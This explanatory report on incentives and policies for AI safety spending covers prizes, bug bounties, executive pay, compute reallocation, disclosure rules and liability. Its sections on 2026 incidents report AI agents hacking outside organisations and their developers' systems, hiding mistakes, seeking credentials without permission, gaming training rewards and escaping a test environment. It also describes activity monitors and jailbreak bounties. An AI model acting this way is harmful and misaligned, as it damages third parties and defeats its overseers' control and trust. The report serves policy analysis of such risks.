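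Programmes have also expanded. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $8,000 a month for compute, about twice the summer rate. A larger budget lets researchers run more experiments on models that outsiders can already use, but it doesn't give them access to a company's unreleased models.

### Prizes and bug bounties

A prize pays only for a result, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. It can also attract people whom no safety organisation would have thought of hiring. Advocates of very large prizes want governments, donors or companies to promise millions or billions of dollars for a breakthrough, such as a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its supervisors.

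A prize has to be large because most entrants will lose and must cover their own costs. Employing five researchers at $300,000 a year each would cost $4.5 million over three years. With a 2% chance of winning, the team would need a prize of at least $225 million to break even on average. A $1 million prize can reward spare-time work or research that someone else has funded, but it can't support a project like that.

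Donors have made a promise on this scale for vaccines. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They could specify in advance which strains a vaccine had to cover and how it should perform. But the first two vaccines to qualify were already far along in development, so it is hard to say how much the promise achieved.

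Nobody can yet write such a specification for a safe AI model. A method might catch every lie told by today's models but fail on a stronger model that lies in a different way. Contestants who know the test will also work on passing it, whether or not that makes models safer. Judges could hold back most of the money until a method had worked on several later models, but contestants would then need funding for even longer.

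Smaller contests have produced ideas but no breakthroughs. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture looks fine, but the AI may know that the diamond is gone. The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000–20,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

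The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022 and 2023, offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, all of which received the lowest prize of $5,000. Wei and colleagues then tested a larger model and found that only four of the 11 tasks still got harder as models grew (*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, 2023). A prize for showing a lasting danger could therefore have gone to a result that no longer held for the next model.

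Bug bounties avoid much of this difficulty because the winner only has to break something. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for getting past an Anthropic safeguard against questions about dangerous weapons. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single method that worked on every forbidden question. In a public test of a later version, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and four got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic paid those four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants. That is cheap, but it paid for a search for known kinds of failure in one safeguard, not for research into new kinds of failure.

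### Tying executives' pay to safety

Managers tend to fund what the people above them reward, so tying executives' bonuses to safety could affect decisions throughout a company. No frontier AI company seems to have disclosed tying executive pay to AI safety research. The closest example is Microsoft's bonus for cybersecurity. Quartz reports that Microsoft added it for fiscal 2025, after Russian state-backed hackers accessed some of its source code.

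Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) shows how little money depended on it. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target cash bonus of $7.5 million. Revenue and operating income determined 70% of it, and security determined 10%. The board scored him at 140% for security, out of a possible 200%, so the security part paid:

10% × $7.5 million × 140% = $1.05 million

His total pay that year was $96.4 million, about 1% of it for security. Most of the rest came from shares, and the number he received depended on revenue growth and Microsoft's share performance. Under the formula in the proxy statement, one more percentage point of growth in Azure and other cloud services would have earned him about $1.2 million of shares at their target value, more than the whole security payment.

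The board also judged security mainly by effort and progress on internal projects, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme. Its published reasons were not based on the number or severity of breaches. Nadella had arguably accepted a bigger penalty before the scheme existed. GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) notes that he asked for a reduction in his 2024 bonus and received $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have been paid.

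Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, reports that Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026 and that weak Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* cites a Seattle Times figure of $10.3 million for that bonus, up from $9.56 million the year before. Both accounts can be right if the bonus would have risen further without the weak Xbox revenue. Neither suggests that his total pay fell as a penalty for poor security.

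Older industries provide better evidence that rewards can improve safety when the results are easy to count. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) describes two mines where miners earned stamps, which they could exchange for goods, if they and their work group avoided injuries. They lost stamps for accidents and for failing to report them. Injuries and their costs fell sharply and stayed low for years, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large US companies cut emissions after linking executive pay to social and environmental goals, although these companies may already have planned to improve.

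Bonuses for low injury counts can also reward workers for not reporting injuries. Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed apprentice carpenters in the United States, and over 30% said injuries at their workplace were rarely or almost never reported. Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt. The survey found little link between reporting and reward schemes, so punishment may discourage reporting more than bonuses do.

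A good record on minor injuries also doesn't show that a company is preventing disasters. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's oil rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The company still called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its overall injury statistics were good. Executives gave the money to a memorial fund after public criticism.

After a panel blew out of one of its airliners in January 2024, Boeing went much further than Microsoft and based 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality. Regulators tightened their oversight of Boeing at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed to any improvement.

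If an AI company rewarded executives for having few reported incidents, they would have a reason to discourage reports, and a catastrophe might not show up in the count until it was too late. Rewarding completed tests, early warnings and fixes confirmed by outsiders would be less likely to cause these problems. Boards would still need to make the reward large enough to compete with what executives gain from growth.

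### How strong the evidence is

The ratings below are for whether each form of payment increases safety effort or makes it more effective.

| Form | Best available evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Higher salaries | Experiments with public-service jobs in Mexico and Uganda | Good for attracting applicants, mixed on motivation, untested for safety research |
| Fellowships | Alumni surveys and programmes' own counts of papers and hires | Moderate that fellows enter the field, weak that fellowships are the reason |
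| Grants | Numbers of applications and awards | Weak |
| Very large prizes | Economic argument and a vaccine commitment | Very weak |
| Small research contests | Two contests with published results | Moderate for producing ideas, weak for solving hard problems |
| Bug bounties | Anthropic's tests of its safeguards | Good for finding specific flaws |
| Safety-linked executive pay | Studies of miners and large US companies; Microsoft's own scores | Moderate for results that are easy to count, very weak for rare catastrophes |

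## What companies promised and moved on their own

Donors can pay for more safety researchers, but only a frontier company can reassign its own engineers and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, apparently without any law or regulator requiring it. Much of what they moved went to security and monitoring rather than safety research, and some of the staff returned to their old jobs within months.

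### The incidents and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google later admitted similar break-ins.

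OpenAI's agents had also compromised the company's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

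Anthropic's pauses were narrower. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped training those models in its riskier environments. By 31 August it had resumed the outside tests and most of the training. Less than two weeks earlier, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Both accounts can be right, because a company can pause training in some environments without slowing its research as a whole.

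### Where OpenAI's compute went

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks agents while they work. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

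OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring used about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. According to Constantin, OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring.

In September, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5–10% of its compute from training to safety. That could be a very large change, since Anthropic's safety research used about 6% of its research compute in July. But OpenAI's August and September posts about the slowdown don't give the figure or define what it includes. In the example above, monitoring alone would take a share of compute within Chen's range, so safety researchers may not have received more chips.

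Restricting one model also freed compute for others. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems because it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, Astra's allocation of reinforcement learning compute fell by 59.2%, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Those percentages imply that the total hardly changed. For every 100 units Astra had used, it lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50.3. If 50.3 was 17.2% of what the others had before, they had about 293 units. The total therefore fell by about 2%, from 393 to 384.

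The data cover only one week and one type of training. Most of Astra's compute in the weeks before had gone to testing the new safeguards, so the drop wasn't simply a loss of capability research. Still, OpenAI concluded that compute naturally shifts to other uses when a company restricts a project. A pause on one model therefore gives safety researchers more time to study that model, but it may do little to slow the company's research.

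### Anthropic's staff moves

Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in April, before the July incidents, although Anthropic disclosed it in its August post about them. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

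The 150 engineers would be about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by October, and probably a slightly larger share of its staff in April. Their work didn't prevent the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledged that it had overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside firms.

Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating instead of doing the task. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. This slowed the teams building new environments, but it also improved the company's products, since customers don't want a coding agent that cheats.

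On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced larger changes. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The 2025 count of the field listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. The new group is much bigger, but nobody outside the company knows how many of its members will do safety research rather than fix security faults. Anthropic says it has found and repaired more than 18,000 of these faults.

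| Resources moved | Announced | Stated total | Type of work | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: about 20% extra compute | August | Inference compute being monitored | Monitoring | No end date given |
| OpenAI: 5–10% of compute | September | Compute, not defined further in OpenAI's posts | "Safety" | Unknown |
| Anthropic: about 150 product engineers | August, for a move begun in April | None | Security, reliability and privacy | Mostly over by early summer |
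| Anthropic: more than 100 employees, after dozens earlier | November | None | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | No end date reported |

Some resources went to safety research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating was possible, to test whether such training could explain the summer's incidents. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment experiments when it moved work to its more secure systems. Neither company has published how much compute or staff time these changes gave researchers.

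### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if safety progress is too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic could use the chips set aside for that training run for other capability research in the meantime, as OpenAI did in August. The news reports don't describe how Anthropic will use them.

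Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause didn't affect updates to its top models released earlier that month.

The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. During that time it may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work, which gives safety researchers a head start. The wait probably slows capability research only slightly. If each new model made that research 10% faster than the last, waiting 14 days would lose about a day and a half of work per model. The wait matters more if it gives researchers time to find a serious fault before the model helps build its successor.

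### What anyone outside has checked

No outsider seems to have verified any of the staff or compute figures. The training delay has somewhat better support. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed on 26 October a delay of more than a month. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the post argues that Anthropic did move something. But outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't be able to see when training starts.

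METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is an outside check on Anthropic's rate of progress, but not on how much it has devoted to safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could in principle also check staffing and compute.

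Outsiders also rely on the companies to disclose the incidents that should prompt such moves. In September, evidence emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed it (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six other incidents from the previous six months, including some in which models hid mistakes and sought credentials without permission (Scripps News).

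### Why promises weaken

A company can easily promise to stop at a danger threshold while its models are far below it. Keeping that promise gets harder as the models approach the threshold, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's unmet 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute was also vague.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leading AI company and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to a summary of TIME's report on the website Security Careers Help. It also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

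When Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the change in October, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The serious argument for this is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, a developer that takes fewer precautions may release the same dangerous model a few months later. The careful company would also have less influence over everyone else.

But the new condition is weakest when companies are closely matched. Suppose three companies have about equally strong models and each believes another is slightly ahead. If all three had Anthropic's policy, none would have to delay, however dangerous they thought their models were.

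OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar weakness. It lets the company relax its safeguards, within limits, after a less careful rival releases an equally dangerous model. This means OpenAI doesn't have to keep safeguards that no longer protect anyone. But if every company adopted the same rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others to just above its own.

Companies have still acted after weakening their promises. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals. But because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it is satisfied, other companies have less reason to slow down than they would if the delay were binding.

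### Why the companies say they acted

OpenAI said it paused in August because developing and testing strong models was becoming more dangerous, even before release. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but he also wanted mandatory safety standards for the whole industry. He still described research on AI that improves itself as the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

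Anthropic presents its restraint as part of a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company push others to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

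If Amodei is right, competition for staff gives companies a selfish reason to do visible safety work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people. He also objects that Anthropic has to race to build stronger AI to lead by example. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

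Amodei's best example of a choice that set Anthropic back came before the July incidents. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so they could improve their defences. Amodei estimates the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that several of Anthropic's choices set it back, but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

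### Self-interest, regulation and the stock market

The incidents gave both companies selfish reasons to spend more on security. When agents attack their own developer's systems, the developer bears much more of the damage than it would if they harmed only strangers, so it has reason to spend more on prevention, as in the earlier accident example. It would spend first on containing its agents and protecting its models from theft, then resume training. OpenAI largely did this in the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes OpenAI as having acted "under duress".

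Self-interest of this kind also fits Anthropic's spring security drive. No public incident had forced the drive, but Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded thieves. Self-interest explains the November delay less well, because Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. But part of the delay does serve to protect the company's models from theft.

Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic chose the delay partly for publicity, because the company's warnings about AI have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising. The essay announcing the delay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But Anthropic had decided to delay before the listing, and had told prospective investors that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that wanted only a higher share price would have had little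 reason to delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

Both companies may also have hoped to influence regulation. By mid-September, California's governor had ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety measures, and a bill in Congress proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who broke a ban on superintelligence. A company that has already adopted a safeguard can ask lawmakers to require something similar of its rivals. Amodei did this in November, when he proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. That is much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days, and a rich company could bear the wait more easily than a small one.

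OpenAI took its first steps on the day it learned that its own systems were compromised, so fear of regulation can't easily explain them. By November, self-interest, expected regulation and sincere concern were all reasons to do more safety work, and the announcements alone don't show which of them mattered. If a rival released a much stronger model in January and Anthropic still extended its delay, that would be better evidence that it was willing to put safety ahead of its commercial interests.

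## Legal minimums, disclosure and liability

A company that voluntarily moves chips and staff to safety research can move them back. Governments could make the change last by setting a minimum for safety spending, requiring companies to publish how they use their compute, or making them pay for more of the harm they cause. By December 2026, several laws required frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but no enacted law seems to have set a minimum share of resources for safety.

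### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposed minimum comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

They start by arguing that stronger models won't become safe by themselves. Some problems get worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests used to check it. Solving these problems may take breakthroughs, yet only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Until researchers solve them, a developer has to choose between building systems it can't make safe and falling behind rivals who take more risks.

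This is a good argument for spending more, but not for spending a third in particular. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors described the share as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but they didn't estimate how much more danger a third would remove than a fifth. They also count work on bias and on defending society against misuse, so a company could reach a third while spending much less than that on safety research.

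No frontier company seems to have adopted the target. Anthropic would have to raise its measured 6% of research compute more than fivefold to reach a third.

### What a larger safety share might achieve

Gan's November 2026 model of how a company divides its compute gives one calculation of what extra safety research would achieve and where the compute for it should come from. The company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model uses the 18-month scenario described earlier and counts the danger only during those 18 months.

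The danger in any month is

(danger of running a model this capable + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the safety knowledge the company has built up. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. The monthly dangers add up to a total, *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets *H* at 1.39 for the starting allocation, which makes the chance 75%.

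A regulator then decides how much customers may lose. In the main case they give up 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute. If customers pay the whole cost at a constant rate, their new share *i* satisfies

√(*i*/45%) = 1 − 0.115, so *i* ≈ 35.2%

Safety research gets the difference, and its share rises from 5% to 14.8%. But Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute, so learning speeds up by a factor of

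½ + ½ × √(14.8/5) ≈ 1.36

Nearly tripling the compute therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. The company does better if it uses more of the safety compute early, because what it learns early reduces the danger of everything that follows. With that timing, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by about half.

The regulator could also take the extra chips from capability research. That delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs the danger of running the current model. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. Gan compares how much each source reduces *H* per unit of value that customers lose:

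| When capability research finishes | Chips taken from customers | Chips taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the released chips | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers could use all the released chips, they would end up with 95% of compute and a delay would cost them a lot, so taking chips from customers now is cheaper than taking them from capability research. If customers could use none of the released chips, they would stay at 45%, and taking chips from capability research is cheaper. The two sources cost the same when customers would end up with 63.5%. This threshold is customers' future share of compute, whereas the 64% in the discussion of Anthropic's accounts is capability research's present share.

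The choice of source matters little in the main case, where also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. It matters more if the regulator asks customers to give up as much as 34.5% of their value instead of 11.5%. Cutting capability research then sacrifices less value, however many chips customers could use later.

Like the results of Gan's race model, these percentages aren't forecasts. They start from the same illustrative 75% risk, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also put the risk under strict regulation at about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve that reduction, so the model assumes that safety research works well. It also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses every chip and that the company has no aims of its own. It therefore leaves out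 the possibility that racing companies might respond to a minimum by doing more capability research.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposes that once AI can fully automate coding, companies should have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. They could instead donate the safety portion to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. The main aim is to slow the development of stronger models while letting companies keep earning revenue.

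These proposals use different totals, which makes them look more alike than they are. The table applies the one-third proposal to Gan's company, treating compute as the budget and keeping all research at 55% of it:

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's constant customer-funded case | 50% | 14.8% | 23% |
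| One-third proposal | 36.7% | 18.3% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | at most 5% | at least 25% | at least 83% |

A company facing any of these minimums would be tempted to relabel capability research as safety research, and a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to object. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of all work that counts towards the safety minimum, along with most of the code. A company that secretly used the chips set aside for safety to do capability research would then pay for all of that research but share the benefit with every competitor. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

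Companies won't want to run safety experiments on code they would have to publish. Researchers might switch to older or simpler systems, and their findings might not apply to newer, more complex ones. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, but let auditors see everything. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it towards 25% if the arrangement produces useful safety research. Governments and companies could pilot a minimum of 5–20% now.

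The minimum for customers also has a loophole. A company could sell chip time to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers do with their models.

### Publishing how companies use compute

Any minimum share depends on someone measuring it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could measure its share in four steps.

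The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Logs for research jobs also record the code and data, and logs for customers' requests record whether the answers later go into training. The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and staff sort the jobs into categories. It publishes each category's share of computing use, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research. An outside auditor then checks the disclosure.

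Dean and Larsen give this example of a company that isn't slowing down:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the answers later used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Safety research would count toward the 4% for other research only if it had almost no effect on capabilities. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models stronger as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which treated work as capability research when it helped both equally. Much research on human feedback would probably count toward the 64% for capability research, so a low figure for other research wouldn't prove that a company neglected safety.

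A small sorting error can also greatly distort the smaller category. If the company mislabelled 4 percentage points of capability research as other research, the published figure for capability research would fall only from 64% to 60%, while the figure for other research would double from 4% to 8%.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. That may be accurate enough to check a slowdown. In their example of a company that is slowing down, capability research takes 20% of compute instead of 66% (the 64% plus the 2% of customer use that feeds training), and an error of 6 percentage points couldn't hide that change. But the same error would be larger than the entire 4% for other research, so a regulator could not rely on the method to enforce a safety minimum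 of 5% and would also need something like the AI Futures Project's publication rule.

The random sample of projects would catch some mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in the "other" category went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from a short description.

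Companies could also do capability research on someone else's chips, or persuade themselves that a doubtful project counts as safety. Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosure to carry legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation with serious penalties. A chief executive who could face liability for a false figure would have good reason to check it.

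Audits would need competent, independent auditors, and there aren't many yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in their numbers, oversight of their work and clear liability rules. It proposes a scale of assurance levels showing how much confidence an audit can support. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its audits would cover a company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, none of which compute figures can show.

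Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want companies to publish much more about how AI is automating their research, but mostly voluntarily. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that a company trains its models to follow.

### What enacted laws make companies pay for

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for advanced AI was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. The main rules require companies to pay for documents, tests and reports:

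| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models |
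| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

Illinois's SB 315 adds to the state rules for frontier developers. None of these measures appears to specify how many safety researchers a company must employ or how much compute they should get. The European rules come closest to setting a minimum for safety work, because their code of practice recommends allowing 20 business days for most outside tests, though this recommendation covers only time, not money or chips.

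Companies can meet most of the American requirements with lawyers, policy staff and testers they already employ. The rules may still help safety researchers indirectly, because a company that has promised in a public framework to test for a danger needs people who can do the test, and California forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But companies largely decide what their frameworks contain.

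Penalties also vary widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic made in revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $1 billion for a company earning at that rate for a year.

The future of the state laws depends partly on Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but as of late November 2026 no federal statute overrode them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use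 internally. It would also bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, wants to amend the bill so that stricter state laws survive.

A Senate draft would go further, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still act faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for compulsory risk management at frontier companies, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

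### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability changes how much a company wants to spend on preventing accidents, but it doesn't set a required amount. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a company that bore a tenth of the loss would have no financial reason to prevent it, while one that bore half would spend $161 million.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors would hold developers responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This would include harms that foreseeably result from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict, so a company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying it didn't know what its model would do. They also want developers to make a detailed case for a model's safety in advance, and to be liable if its claims turn out to be false.

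But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the law makes the company in the example responsible for the full $10 billion, but its assets are worth only $1 billion. It still bears a tenth of the loss and still has no reason to spend anything on prevention. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could solve this by making the company pay for the risk before an accident happens. The result depends on how the insurer sets the premium:

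| Premium | Company's best spending on prevention | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the expected loss, given the company's precautions | $230 million | 1% |
| Half the expected loss | $161 million | 2% |
| The same whatever precautions the company takes | $0 | 10% |

Insurance can lead a company to spend less on prevention if the premium doesn't depend on the precautions it takes, a problem economists call moral hazard. A company with $10 billion of its own would spend $230 million on prevention if it had no insurance, but nothing once an insurer had agreed to cover the whole loss for a fixed price.

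Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting a company, charging it less for good safety practices, leaving it to pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover it. Trout also collects cases in which insurers paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. In other cases, they underpriced their policies to win customers, settled for box-checking, or encouraged clients to hide information that could create liability. He concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates.

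Trout expects the largest gains from insuring catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because customers already press companies to fix everyday faults and executives are especially likely to underestimate rare disasters. He proposes a compulsory scheme that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they would own together. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since it would still bear the risk itself. Although Trout works for an AI insurer, he argues against a broader requirement that would bring insurers more business.

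Insurance is weakest against the worst outcomes. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. A company that expects a government bailout will treat part of the risk as someone else's. And an insurer has little reason to charge for the risk of a disaster so large that nobody could make the insurer pay the claims.

### Whether required spending would reduce risk

A minimum share measures what a company puts into safety research, so a company can meet it without learning much. It could meet a compute minimum by running the same experiments many more times, or by choosing projects that use many chips over ones that need careful thought. Even in Gan's model, where safety research works well, extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns.

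The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk better in principle than a compute minimum. Independent assessors with access to a company's systems would estimate the danger of its work, and the government might require the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe to stay below 1% each month. The company could then lower its risk in whatever way worked best, such as using a less efficient but safer design or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. However, nobody can measure a 1% risk the way an auditor can count chip-hours, so a compute minimum, though cruder, is harder to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. The risk limit might also do little for research that produces results only years later.

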